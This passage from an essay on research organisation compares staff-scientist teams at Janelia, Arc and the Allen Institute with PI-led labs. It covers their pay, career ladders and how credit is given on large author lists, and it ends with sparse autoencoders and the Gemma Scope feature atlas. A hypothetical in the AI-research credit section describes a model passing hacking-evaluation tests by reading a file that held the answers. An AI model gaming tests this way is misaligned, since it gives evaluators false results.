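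This study compared two groups of PIs with university labs who differed only in their funding, so it does not test lab structure. People still often cite it in favour of institutes like Janelia and Arc. The result supports Arc's eight-year terms for core investigators. It may apply equally to staff teams, since an engineer who cannot lose her job over one failed instrument may also try bolder designs.

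Among 477,702 papers that acknowledged grants from five major government funders, Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or scientists who promise a specific result may feel obliged to deliver it. Either way, a small lab may need freedom as well as small size to produce the disruptive work that people praise small labs for.

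### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a staff-scientist team with a PI-led lab, and combining them would not provide that comparison. Scientists choose their problems and their colleagues together. Mapping 166,000 fly neurons takes a team, for example, while a theorist with a new idea seldom needs a hundred colleagues. Differences between their papers may therefore come from the problem rather than the team. Wu and colleagues accounted for subject mainly by sorting papers into ten broad fields, so a lab that studies one gene and a team that images a whole brain could both count as biology. They also tried a finer measure, based on the words in titles and abstracts, on 45,553 papers.

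The teams in these studies are also small compared with some staff-scientist teams. Papers with ten or fewer authors make up 98% of the original sample, while the Allen Brain Observatory needed more than 50 people. Author counts don't show an institute's size either, since one with hundreds of staff can publish a paper with four authors.

Citations are a poor measure of what staff teams make, because a scientist who downloads a dataset may cite a paper about it, mention only the website or leave it out entirely. Users of one popular Janelia dataset, for example, seldom cite it. The disruption index also depends on which papers users cite. When GENIE improves a lab's prototype sensor, which is the kind of work Janelia pays the team to do, its paper scores as development if users cite the prototype too and as disruptive if they don't.

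Sundquist and Matthews (2016) wrote *Staff scientists in the workforce* on behalf of the public affairs committee of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, which wanted American labs to rely less on trainees and more on staff scientists. They knew of no "rigorous, data-driven, systematic assessment" of the alternatives. They noted that staff scientists cost more per head, but said a fair account would also include trainees' tuition, the time spent teaching them and the cost of replacing them when they leave, and would compare what each kind of lab produced.

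They thought such a study was possible because the different models already existed. Some university labs consist almost entirely of trainees, while the NIH's own laboratories and many research institutes rely more on permanent staff. They asked Congress, the NIH and the National Academy of Sciences to include the question in a national review of policies for young researchers, and received encouraging replies. Nobody appears to have published such a study since.

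Janelia could supply some of the missing evidence. It has run labs and project teams on one campus, with the same funder and shared facilities, for more than a decade. It could compare what each tool or dataset cost, how long it took and how many outside labs still use it. Labs and teams would still be working on different problems, but Janelia's labs have released some sensors with help from the GENIE project team and others without it. Comparing those sensors would be fairer than any comparison based on citation databases.

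## What career can a scientist have without leading a lab?

The Allen Institute's pipelines and Janelia's project teams depend on scientists who stay for years and never lead a lab. At a university, a staff scientist can lose her job when the PI's grant runs out, even if she did it well, and promotion is rare because the only senior post in the lab belongs to the PI.

Thompson and Chapin (2022), in *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia*, describe three options for someone who has finished a doctorate or a postdoc and likes doing research. She can become a professor and spend most of her time managing people and applying for grants, take a staff job with less pay and status, or leave the university, as many do.

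A PI may want to keep an experienced scientist, but the grant system discourages it. Thompson and Chapin call this the "research scientist tax". An experienced scientist costs a grant as much as two or three graduate students. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of university research, also judges proposals partly on their wider benefits, which include supporting students. A proposal that funds one scientist instead of three students is therefore weaker on that criterion, and few PIs will take the risk when competition is fierce. This incentive would exist even if every reviewer admired staff scientists, though Thompson and Chapin do not estimate how many staff posts are lost this way.

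Thompson, who has a doctorate in earth science, knew PIs in the field who were desperate to hire software engineers but had no money for them, so they relied almost entirely on graduate students. When a student finishes her degree and leaves, a project that depends on her program declines because nobody else can maintain the code.

*The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) gives an estimate that a third of British university researchers have worked on temporary contracts for more than ten years. Menard and Shinton interviewed some of these researchers at one university, and one group, whom they call "candidates", still wanted a traditional academic career. Such people can spend most of their working lives in supporting roles that their employers treat as a brief stage of training.

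### Careers in supporting roles

*Changing demographics of scientific careers*, a 2018 study by Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, followed the publications of 109,514 scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics, most of them astronomers. Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* reports that supporting scientists, who helped to write papers but never led one, grew from 25% of authors in the 1960s to 60%. Careers also became shorter. Half of a 1960s cohort had stopped publishing after 35 years, while half of a cohort that started about 50 years later had stopped after only five.

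These figures probably overstate how much people's jobs have changed, because larger teams automatically have more supporting authors. Suppose 100 scientists each work on one paper, and each paper has one lead author. In teams of two, they write 50 papers and 50 of them never lead. In teams of five, they write 20 papers and 80 never lead. Short careers also increase the share who never lead, since someone who publishes for two years has little time to lead a paper. Many of the 60% were probably students and postdocs rather than long-serving specialists.

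People who stop publishing may still be doing science. The researchers could not tell where they went, but Walsh suggests teaching, research administration and industry as likely destinations. A technician whose PI leaves her off the author list also disappears from the database, even if she still works in the same lab.

Scientists who led papers tended to last longer if they had published more in their first five years, but the researchers found nothing that predicted which supporting scientists would last. This would make sense if a supporting scientist's job depends mainly on whether somebody else wins a grant. Alternatively, publication records may miss what makes these people valuable, such as skill with a difficult microscope.

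### More staff, but still more postdocs

More recent counts cover all the sciences, including biology. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys universities every year. Its *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* counts a record 69,877 postdocs in 2024 and a record 35,142 "nonfaculty researchers", who have a doctorate but are neither professors nor postdocs. That is about two postdocs for every nonfaculty researcher. The ratio is probably higher in biology and biomedicine, with 20,234 postdocs in 2024 and, by the ASCB's count, a little over 8,000 staff scientists.

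The number of staff researchers has grown faster than the number of postdocs since 2020, by 18.5% (about 5,500 people) compared with 6.4% (about 4,200). The trend reversed in the latest year, when universities added about 4,000 postdocs and only 800 staff researchers. Clinical medicine added 820 staff researchers, so all the other fields together lost about 20.

Many postdocs also face a legal obstacle to staff jobs. In 2024, 58% of postdocs in the United States were on temporary visas. The Allen Institute recently advertised for a junior scientist and said it would not sponsor a work visa for the post. A postdoc from abroad would need another way to get permission to work before applying.

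### What "permanent" means

Arc described its first technology-center jobs as "permanent, fully funded positions". Rubin and O'Shea write that Janelia offers well-paid, long-term research careers to people who do not lead labs, but that no HHMI job at any level is permanent.

The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because in nearly all of the United States an employer can dismiss staff at any time unless a contract prevents it. A permanent post there normally has no end date, but the job is not guaranteed. "Fully funded" may be the more valuable half of Arc's phrase, since it means a scientist's salary does not depend on a grant.

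At least one job at the Allen Institute depends on a grant, as many jobs in university labs do. The institute wanted a junior scientist to join a project to control neurons with magnetic fields and test the method in mouse models of Alzheimer's disease. The NIH is funding the project for five years in two phases. In grants of this type, the second phase normally depends on results from the first. The scientist would have colleagues in a large institute, which may find her other work if the grant ends.

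Two jobs at one institute can also carry different risks. The Arc Institute listed openings for two scientists in functional genomics, the large-scale study of what genes do. One would work in Silvana Konermann's lab and the other in a technology center, on the Virtual Cell Initiative. The first scientist could lose the job if Konermann left, and the second could lose it if the institute changed its goals.

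On the same list, five of the ten openings in Arc's labs were for postdocs, compared with none of the seven in its technology centers.

Most of Janelia's scientists are staff. The campus had more than 350 scientists in 2019, and subtracting the group leaders, postdocs and students leaves roughly four staff for every group leader.

### Pay and promotion

All three institutes put pay ranges in their job adverts. The Allen Institute's figures below come from its adverts for *Scientist I*, the next grade up (2026), *Scientist III* (2026) and *Software Engineer II* (2026). Arc's come from its adverts for *Senior Research Associate, Single Cell Screening* and *Scientist, Cell Engineering*. Janelia's come from HHMI's adverts for *Research Specialist II*, *Manager of Molecular Genomics and Flow Cytometry* and a postdoc.

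| Employer | Post | Annual base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute | Scientist I | $86,150–$106,650 |
| Allen Institute | Scientist II | $105,600–$130,650 |
| Allen Institute | Scientist III | $128,050–$160,050 |
| Allen Institute | Software engineer II | $119,650–$149,550 |
| Arc Institute | Senior research associate | $87,000–$114,250 |
| Arc Institute | Scientist | $121,250–$159,500, plus a discretionary bonus |
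| HHMI (Janelia) | Postdoc, starting | $74,200 |
| HHMI (Janelia) | Research specialist II | $81,950–$133,210 |
| HHMI (Janelia) | Manager, molecular genomics and flow cytometry | $105,779–$171,891 |

Arc pays new scientists far more than the Allen Institute does. Both asked for a doctorate and at most two or three years of research since, yet Arc's lowest salary is higher than the Allen Institute's highest, and the gap between the midpoints of their ranges is about 46%. Palo Alto is more expensive to live in than Seattle, which offsets some of the difference. Arc also recruits heavily from biotech companies and promised to match their salaries.

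The pay ranges for the Allen Institute's three scientist grades barely overlap, and each grade's midpoint is about 22% higher than that of the grade below. A scientist at the top of her range can therefore earn much more only by moving up a grade, so the rules for promotion matter a great deal to her.

Janelia's pay ranges are much wider. HHMI usually hires a new research specialist between the minimum of the range and its midpoint, $102,500, which leaves room for years of raises without a new title. The job requires a master's degree and at least five years in a core facility. Even at the minimum, a research specialist earns 10% more than a new postdoc, who has a doctorate. Postdocs accept lower pay for the chance to lead a lab later, so the position makes little sense for anyone who does not want to lead one.

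A specialist at the top of her pay range also earns slightly more than the midpoint for a manager at Janelia in the same kind of work, so she can do well without managing anybody. But the manager's whole pay scale is 29% higher, so managing still pays better.

If management is the only way up, an institute can end up moving its best microscopist into a management job she does badly. Technology companies solved much of this problem by creating a second career ladder for technical staff. Thompson and Chapin describe senior engineers who rise by taking on harder technical decisions, for example by designing a critical system or guiding a team's choices, while still doing mostly hands-on work.

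The institutes all have some version of the second ladder. The Allen Institute lists scientists and senior scientists separately from managers and senior managers. Arc planned for each center to have research associates, senior scientists and principal scientists as well as group leaders. HHMI has project scientists and principal scientists. Its publishing policy for 2026, *Immediate Access To Research*, applies to them on the same terms as to Janelia's group leaders, so HHMI evidently expects them to publish their own research.

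Rubin and O'Shea report that in 2019, three-quarters of the researchers at Janelia with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. If all of its 45 or so group leaders earned that much, about 135 other researchers did too. In today's money, $100,000 in 2019 was worth about $125,000. Some of the 135 were probably managers, but the contrast with a university lab is still striking, since the PI there is usually the only researcher with a well-paid job that lasts.

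Even an institute that pays well must decide how to judge its scientists' work. Janelia rewards collaboration through performance reviews, and Arc does so through pay. Arc's yearly bonus depends on both individual and institute performance, which should discourage scientists from guarding their own results. It could also annoy someone who does excellent work in a year when the institute does badly.

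### Why staff stay or leave

Job adverts show that a staff scientist's work can be narrow or broad. Janelia's research specialist checks edited DNA in large numbers of samples, writes reports for the labs that sent them, keeps the facility running and may also help introduce new methods. The Allen Institute's junior scientist designs experiments, analyses the data and leads the writing of papers. Arc's cell-engineering scientist compares tools for switching genes on and off, chooses the best and advises labs across the institute. All three jobs need skill, but the Janelia job leaves much less room for the scientist's own ideas.

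Some scientists prefer not to lead a lab. Nirmala Iyer, an electron microscopy specialist at Janelia, says on an HHMI careers page that her job takes "practice, patience, and attention to detail" and pushes her to think harder. HHMI chose the quotation to attract applicants, so it is weak evidence of how staff in general feel. But it does show that helping others answer their questions can be what draws someone to a job, rather than something they settle for.

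Rubin and O'Shea add that staff scientists can take on slow, risky projects that would not suit a postdoc, and that Janelia rewards them for taking part. This argument works only if staff believe their jobs will last. Janelia's 2026 decision to close its rodent labs will have made that harder to believe, even for staff in other groups.

Shared funding can also fail suddenly. The Broad Institute, a large biomedical research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, laid off 75 people on 26 June 2025. Its director blamed expected cuts in federal research money, according to The Tech's *The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard lays off 75 employees* (2025). Fifty-three of those laid off were administrators, and 22 worked in its data science group or its drug development center, which are professional teams much like Arc's technology centers. The Broad cut these jobs before it knew the full effect on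 its budget. A PI with three years left on a grant could have kept her staff until the grant ended.

An institute's location also affects how easily staff can leave. A scientist at Arc can change employer without moving house, since Silicon Valley has many biotech and software companies. Janelia's campus is remote, and many of its people live there, with child care on site. This probably helps Janelia keep staff, but it makes losing a job there more disruptive, because some people would also lose their home and their child's nursery place.

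An institute should worry most about losing people who take a long time to train. Suppose a new employee produces nothing useful while learning the job, and then works at full speed until she leaves. If her salary is S, she stays T years and she needs L years to learn, then each useful year costs the institute

S × T / (T − L)

If a person with an annual salary of S needs a year to learn the job and stays for two, she costs the institute 2S per useful year. If she stays for four, the cost falls to 1.33S. The institute could therefore pay her 50% more and still break even, provided the raise persuaded her to stay the extra two years. FlyEM's proofreaders, who correct maps of the fly brain, need only about two months of training, so the same calculation justifies a raise of less than 5% for them.

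Learners do some useful work from the start, so these figures are too high, but the comparison between the two jobs holds. It suggests that an institute should spend its money on keeping the engineer who understands an unusual microscope, and accept more turnover in jobs that newcomers can learn quickly.

Training people early is another way to fill staff posts. The Allen Institute's *2026 ASPIRE Applicant Guidelines* (2025) describe a year-long internship for recent graduates. Each intern gets a mentor and their own project, and gives a presentation the following May. The programme is open to people who want careers in research support or administration as well as those who want to do a doctorate. The institute also employs a career development partner, a role that few university labs could support.

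### Paying for staff posts

Because universities rely on grants, they cannot easily copy these arrangements, so reformers have concentrated on what the grants pay for. The US National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, offers a Research Specialist Award that pays the salary of a scientist who works within another researcher's cancer research programme. The award is in the scientist's name, which should protect her when the PI's grant runs out, although she still needs a lab to host her.

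Thompson and Chapin proposed two further experiments in 2022. In the first, the NSF would pay for research software engineers, who build and maintain scientists' software, in the labs of early-career professors. The target would be at least one engineer for every three graduate students. In the second, the NSF or the NIH would pay for five to seven years of salaries and equipment in labs that a new PI and an experienced staff scientist run together.

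The first proposal deals directly with the research scientist tax, because a PI could ask for an engineer without giving up students. The second would help fewer people, because a scientist who runs half a lab is close to being a PI and has to do some of the management she may have wanted to avoid. Thompson and Chapin argue that two founders would divide these duties according to their strengths, as founders of start-up companies often do. They give the AbuGoot Lab at MIT and the Carpenter–Singh Lab at the Broad as examples, but successful partnerships are weak evidence of how well two people matched by a grant scheme would work together.

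Italy has tried spending on a much larger scale. *Science's temporary workforce* (Paterlini, 2026) reports that after the pandemic, the government put more than €11 billion of European Union recovery money into research and created thousands of new jobs, which many people hoped would lead to lasting careers. The first contracts are now expiring, and many of the researchers say they face the same sudden end to their jobs as before. A temporary fund can pay for a great deal of research, but the jobs will outlast it only if somebody commits permanent money.

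American universities increased their number of staff researchers by nearly a fifth in four years without a reform on that scale. This may be because research now needs more specialists, or because people were less willing to become postdocs, whose numbers fell in 2021 and 2022. A larger staff does not guarantee better careers, because universities can hire 5,500 more people on short contracts with no prospect of promotion.

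### Competing with AI companies

AI safety organisations, which test AI models or study how to make them safe, compete with frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, for many of the same engineers. Biology institutes have begun to face this competition too. HHMI now employs "AI Scientists" and machine-learning researchers, and Arc has advertised for a director of machine learning for its Alzheimer's work.

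Pay scales for software staff already reflect the wider market. At the Allen Institute, the midpoint for a software engineer II is 14% above that for a scientist II, although level II may not mean the same thing on both ladders. The gap is likely to be much wider for an engineer who can work on large AI models, because a frontier lab can add shares to a salary and a non-profit or government institute cannot.

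Suppose an AI safety organisation's engineers need six months to learn its testing systems. By the earlier formula, it could afford to pay them about 17% more if the raise kept them for four years instead of two. That would cover the Allen Institute's premium for software engineers, but probably not the gap between non-profit and frontier-lab salaries.

The organisation would therefore have to attract people in other ways, such as by giving them more say over what to test, the freedom to publish awkward results, or senior technical jobs that do not involve managing a team. Some engineers will still leave for a frontier lab's own safety team. The field keeps their skills, but the outside organisation loses the person who understood its tests and must train a replacement while new models keep arriving.

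Long contracts would help, but they require long-term funding. Arc could promise permanent posts because its donors had committed money for many years. An organisation with only two years of funding cannot credibly offer an engineer four years of work, even if she would accept a lower salary.

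## Who gets credit for a dataset that a hundred people made?

An engineer benefits more from the freedom to publish if her next employer can tell what she did on the paper. In biology, employers judge this mainly from the order of the authors. The first author usually did most of the work, the last is usually the PI who supervised it, and the others are listed in between, often in descending order of contribution. Economists often list authors alphabetically instead, as Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, which describes authorship as the main currency of academic credit.

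The biologists' convention suits a small lab, where one postdoc can carry a study from start to finish. On a pipeline, nobody does most of the work, and a team of 100 has only two prominent places to offer on each paper. If the team published one large paper a year and its members took turns as first author, each would be first once every 100 years. Teams can name joint first or joint senior authors, as Arc did with six joint senior authors on the State paper, but the label loses its value if too many people share it.

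### One engineer among 101 authors

The Allen Institute's map of cell types in the mouse brain is a good test of what an author list can show. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in about 7 million single cells, sorted them into 5,322 types and used a second method to find where each type sits in the brain. Most of the work took place at the Allen Institute, and a Harvard lab supplied some of the spatial data.

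The paper has 101 authors. The first eight and the last 19 are listed out of alphabetical order, presumably because they had larger roles. The other 74 are listed alphabetically, from Aliya Abdelhak to Katelyn Ward.

Cliff Slaughterbeck, who managed a group that built instruments for the Allen Institute's pipelines, is 74th on that list because his surname begins with S. He would be tenth if it were Adams. A biologist on a hiring committee who had only the list might think he did very little.

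The committee would learn that his colleagues thought he deserved authorship, which many technicians in small labs don't get. It would not learn whether he designed a machine for this project, kept one running or managed the people who did. The institute's web page about him gives a better idea of his job, though not of his part in the atlas.

Some people on such a list make decisions that shape the result. The first round of quality control on the atlas removed about 2.7 million of the 7 million cells. Thresholds that were too loose could have let damaged cells appear on the map as new types, and thresholds that were too strict could have removed rare types. Choosing them was an important scientific judgement, but readers can't tell from the order of the names who made it.

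Other large projects list almost all their authors alphabetically. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped the wiring of the same piece of brain. The Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton shared the work. The paper's 96 authors appear in nearly alphabetical order, from Bae to Zhang. Sebastian Seung, whose Princeton lab supplied software for the project, is about two-thirds of the way down. This is fair in that nobody gains from arguing over position, but a citation to "Bae and colleagues" names Bae mostly because of alphabetical order.

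### What contribution statements add

Many journals now ask authors to state what each of them did. The most popular format is the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a list of 14 roles that came into general use in 2015 and became a formal American standard in 2022. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the tasks in each role.

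| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas, questions and overall goals |
| Methodology | Design of methods or models |
| Software | Writing, testing and maintaining code |
| Validation | Checking that results are reliable and repeatable |
| Formal analysis | Statistics, mathematics or computation on the data |
| Investigation | Running experiments and collecting data |
| Resources | Supplying samples, animals, instruments or computing |
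| Data curation | Cleaning, labelling and storing data for reuse |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first version |
| Writing – review and editing | Commenting on and revising drafts |
| Visualization | Making figures and videos |
| Supervision | Overseeing and mentoring the researchers |
| Project administration | Schedules, budgets and logistics |
| Funding acquisition | Raising the money |

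Under CRediT, one person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. The roles describe contributions but do not determine who deserves to be an author. In 2024, nearly 850,000 papers in one large database, or 22.5%, used CRediT.

Contribution statements work well for short author lists. Rubin and O'Shea's 2019 paper about Janelia credits both with the ideas and the analysis but only Rubin with the first draft, a distinction readers could not have learned from author order alone.

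A committee would learn much less from a CRediT statement for 101 authors. An instrument builder such as Slaughterbeck would probably come under Resources, which covers both providing instruments and keeping track of supplies, so an engineer who designed a new microscope could get the same label as a colleague who managed the stock of chemicals. Matching people to labels could also be hard, because many statements identify authors by their initials, and "J.G." could be any of seven people on the atlas paper. Hosseini and colleagues, who help to run CRediT, acknowledge that researchers still need shared norms for assigning roles among hundreds of authors.

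The larger risk is that nobody records an engineer's work. *Open Research Indicators*, by Arthur, Barnett and colleagues, describes an analysis of 30,054 papers in which nearly every contribution statement credited someone with the ideas and the writing. Software, resources, validation and visualisation were among the tasks least often credited to anyone. Part of this gap exists because some papers need no new software, but staff engineers often do these tasks.

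A few sentences about what each person did would be more useful than a label. In *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) describe a format from a lab at the University of Calgary that combines adapted CRediT roles with levels of contribution and free-form notes. A note on a hypothetical engineer might explain that she redesigned the tissue slicer and cut the share of ruined slices from 8% to 2%, and a committee could ask her about that in an interview. At 30 words each, notes on 101 people would take about 3,000 words, which is a lot for a printed page but would fit easily in an online supplement.

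Any contribution statement depends on the honesty and memory of the people who write it. Solen and colleagues found that authors easily forget who did what by the end of a project, and that students may feel pressure to over-credit their supervisors.

### Making the team or the dataset citable

An institute can also name a team as an author. Janelia lists its CellMap Project Team, which makes detailed three-dimensional images of cells in tissue, as an author on Figshare, a website for sharing research data. The entry describes the team's purpose and names no individuals. Anyone who uses the data can credit the team that made them, and the name stays the same when members join or leave.

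A former member gains little from this unless the team also publishes who belonged to it and when. Kiermer and colleagues add that credit has to come with responsibility. No one person can vouch for every step of a large project, so they want each author to answer for their own part, and at least one to make sure somebody investigates any problem. A reader who finds a fault in a team's data can write to the team, but someone investigating possible fraud needs to know who did what. A team name with a dated list of members and roles would give both the reader and the investigator what they need.

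Datasets and software can also have their own authors and permanent identifiers, so users can cite them directly. Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues (2024) wrote *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* to help universities weigh this kind of work in hiring, promotion and tenure. Separate authorship particularly helps people who join a project late. For example, an engineer who joins three years after the original paper and keeps its software running can be an author of the next release.

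Citation counts miss many uses of a dataset because users often fail to cite it, as with the popular one from Janelia. Even a perfect count would measure how useful the whole dataset was, and would be the same for the person who designed it and the person who uploaded it.

Bae and colleagues' project gave some of its members more individual credit by publishing companion papers alongside the shared one. Sven Dorkenwald, one of the shared paper's 96 authors, was first author of a paper on software for annotating wiring diagrams. Brendan Celii led one on automated proofreading, and Casey Schneider-Mizell led one on which targets particular neurons connect to. Each can show an employer their own work as well as their place on the team. However, an institute has to give people time to write such papers, and some jobs on a pipeline, such as breeding the mice, seldom produce enough new material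 for one.

### Credit inside the institute

An institute can reward its own staff without relying on journals. Janelia says it recognises both intellectual and experimental contributions to shared work when it hires people, allocates resources and decides authorship, as well as in performance reviews. Rubin and O'Shea do not describe how reviewers weigh a contribution to someone else's project against a paper of one's own, or give examples of people who benefited. Still, a manager who works with an engineer every week should be able to judge her work better than someone who sees only an author list.

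For a project-team engineer on GENIE or FlyEM who stays at the institute, a raise and a more senior grade for good shared work are enough credit, whatever her place in the author list. This internal recognition helps a postdoc less, because he must leave within five years and can't take a performance review with him, though his manager can put the same judgements in a reference. A senior title on a technical job ladder is more useful than a review when changing jobs, because other employers can read it on a CV.

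GeekWire quotes Koch and Jones's call for "a maximal sharing" of responsibilities and credit. Such sharing may help a team work together, but the more evenly a team shares credit, the less an outsider can learn from it about any one member.

Graham Johnson, a team director at the Allen Institute for Cell Science, recalled that some early job candidates feared becoming a cog in a machine, without first or last authorship on prominent papers. He told Tompa, in *Not just a cog*, that other employers still sought out his scientists and engineers, and that they were invited to speak as often as they would have been in an academic lab. This is weak evidence, because Tompa writes for the institute, Johnson was helping to run it, and he gave no figures. But his claim is plausible for people with scarce technical skills, especially if their next employer is a company that can test those skills directly.

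### Do hiring committees use contribution statements?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether contribution statements change who gets hired or promoted. Kiermer and colleagues, who strongly support the statements, write that no robust mechanism ensures that assessment committees consider contributors who are not authors.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. In 2017 a team from Georgia Tech and the University of Passau surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. According to Georgia Tech, respondents found contribution statements helpful for learning what skills each person had brought, but still used author order to judge how much each person had done and who deserved most of the credit. CRediT was then only two years old, and attitudes may have changed. More recently, some senior PIs, the kind of people who sit on hiring committees, told Solen and colleagues in informal conversations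 that they had never read the statements or paid attention to them.

Universities also struggle to collect information about contributors' roles. In a British pilot study, two companies used software to search thousands of papers from 2023 for CRediT roles. Arthur and colleagues report that the software counted some chance uses of the same words as roles, and missed some roles that authors had described in their own words, such as "conceptualized the study". Leeds lets its researchers record their roles but does not require them to or check what they enter, and Newcastle's system had no place to enter roles.

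Even complete records might not be comparable across papers. Arthur and colleagues describe a psychology project in which researchers independently read detailed accounts of other people's work and assigned CRediT roles to it. They agreed poorly on both the number and the type of roles. A committee comparing two candidates' roles could therefore mistake differences in how people filled in the forms for differences in the work.

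Contribution statements may do more good before publication. When researchers in its own laboratories dispute authorship, the NIH gives them a spreadsheet of the 14 roles and asks them to mark what each person did. According to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, this helps because it makes both sides use the same vocabulary. One person in Solen and colleagues' survey had written down contributions to argue for first authorship on a paper. If such arguments succeed, a statement can help someone's career by changing the author order that committees see, even if they never read the statement itself.

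Researchers could settle much of this by sending committees the same invented CVs, with contribution statements attached to a random half, and checking whether the middle authors did better with the statements.

### Does team credit hide original ideas?

Some scientists object that shared credit treats an original idea as one more task. CRediT encourages this because its roles are easy to count. Someone who only thought of the experiment has one role, while a colleague who ran it, analysed it and drew the figures has three. A participant in Solen and colleagues' survey called this unfair because readers would count tasks instead of considering how significant each one was. Equal credit can also protect people who do little. Susanne Rafelski, Johnson's fellow team director, hated group work at school because she ended up doing other people's share.

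She thinks the Allen Institute avoids the problem by hiring people who want to work in a team. Careful hiring reduces free-riding, but outsiders still can't tell who had the idea. The better reply is that author order also hides originality. If a student has the idea and her PI is the last author, many readers will assume the PI thought of it. An early-career professor in the same survey thought statements could expose supervisors who get credit for their students' work, and another participant wanted to use them to show that students "have ideas and take the leadership".

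How much the objection matters depends on the job. A committee choosing a new PI needs to know whether the candidate can find good questions, and it can't learn that from a line in a 101-author paper. The candidate should have led a companion paper or something similar. A committee hiring an engineer for a pipeline mostly needs to know whether her systems worked and whether colleagues could rely on her. A specific note and a frank reference are better evidence of that than first authorship.

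### Credit in AI research

Contribution statements are uncommon in data visualisation and human–computer interaction, the two branches of computing that Solen and colleagues studied. Authors in these fields list the main contributor first and the supervisor last, much as biologists do. The 21 survey respondents, mostly recruited through McNutt's collaborators, disagreed about whether statements were worth the trouble, and several complained that CRediT suits the physical sciences better than their own work. For example, it has no role for designing a product or a study's recruitment, and it uses "Visualization" to mean making figures, which is confusing in a field whose subject is visualisation.

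Solen, Willett and McNutt describe their contributions in plain prose. McNutt designed, ran and funded the study, and he and Solen analysed the survey answers. Willett began as a participant and joined as an author after the analysis, because he knew a lot about the subject. A list of roles would have left out this order of events, which helps readers see whose judgement shaped the findings.

Research on AI safety is likely to have the same trouble with CRediT, because so much of the work is code. Suppose 20 people publish an evaluation of how well a new model can break into computer systems. One engineer built the simulated network, another wrote the program that scores the attempts, and a third tidied up the charts. All three could be listed under Software. A fourth discovered that the model was passing some tests by reading a file that contained the answers, and fixed the problem. Without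 her, the published result would have been wrong, yet she might get the same label as the others, or "Validation" at best. A future employer would learn far more from one sentence about what she found.

A standing evaluation team makes the problem worse, because it runs similar tests on one model after another. The engineer who maintains the tests may be a middle author on ten reports and first author on none. If each version of the test software had its own citable release, with notes on who changed what, she could show a record of steady work.

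AI systems increasingly do part of this work, but most journals do not credit them as authors. Kiermer and colleagues found that every journal in their survey with a policy on AI authorship refused to list AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot be held responsible for its mistakes. An engineer who has an AI system write a test is therefore responsible for that test.

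## Which parts of interpretability research suit a pipeline, and which a small lab?

Interpretability research also benefits from engineers who maintain software for years, such as the one who looks after an evaluation team's tests, because some of its experiments are very large. It needs people who think of new ways to look inside a model and drop the ones that fail, too. Most projects pass through five stages, which need different people.

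| Stage | What it needs | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method | Researchers with ideas and the freedom to abandon them | Small lab |
| Scaling it up | Engineers, fast storage and a great deal of computing | Pipeline |
| Labelling the results | One procedure, repeated millions of times | Pipeline |
| Checking them | Routine measurements, and sceptics who question the measurements | Both |
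| Serving tools to others | Reliable software and machines that stay on | Standing staff, as in a core facility |

### Breaking a model's activity into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because most of the model's neurons, its computing units, respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

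A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the list of activations, x, as a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from the long list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and the offsets b during training. The function σ sets small entries to zero. In JumpReLU, the version Google DeepMind uses, each entry has its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.9 stays the same and a value of 0.3 becomes zero. Each entry in f is a feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

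Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge, λ, for every active feature:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

Suppose one SAE has an error of 3 and uses 40 features, while another has an error of 2 and uses 100. If λ is 0.01, their losses are 3.4 and 3.0, and the second is better. If λ is 0.05, their losses are 5 and 7, and the first is better. Researchers therefore have to choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of features.

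Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find, then work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it. One feature shown in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) activates on text about online scams, including the phrases "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam".

A feature atlas is a set of SAEs that covers a whole model, ideally with a label for each feature. It needs to be complete for much the same reason as an atlas of genes. Someone following a computation from layer to layer will lose track of it at any layer the atlas doesn't cover.

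### Two atlases of Google's open models

Earlier projects usually trained SAEs on one layer of a modern language model, and some of those models were private. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third.

They first ran billions of tokens of text through the models and saved the activations at three points in each layer. The activations for eight billion tokens at a single point in the middle-sized model filled about 100 terabytes, and the whole project stored about 20 petabytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage also let them retrain an SAE whenever they liked, much as the Allen Institute's stored recordings let anyone redo the later steps.

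The team next had to read the data fast enough. A single SAE needed more than a gigabyte per second, and they wanted to train several on the same activations with different values of λ. They built shared servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to all the training jobs. If one job crashed or fell behind, the servers could supply the batches it had missed.

Gemma Scope's main release had more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million features. Training them took over a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which few university labs could have paid for.

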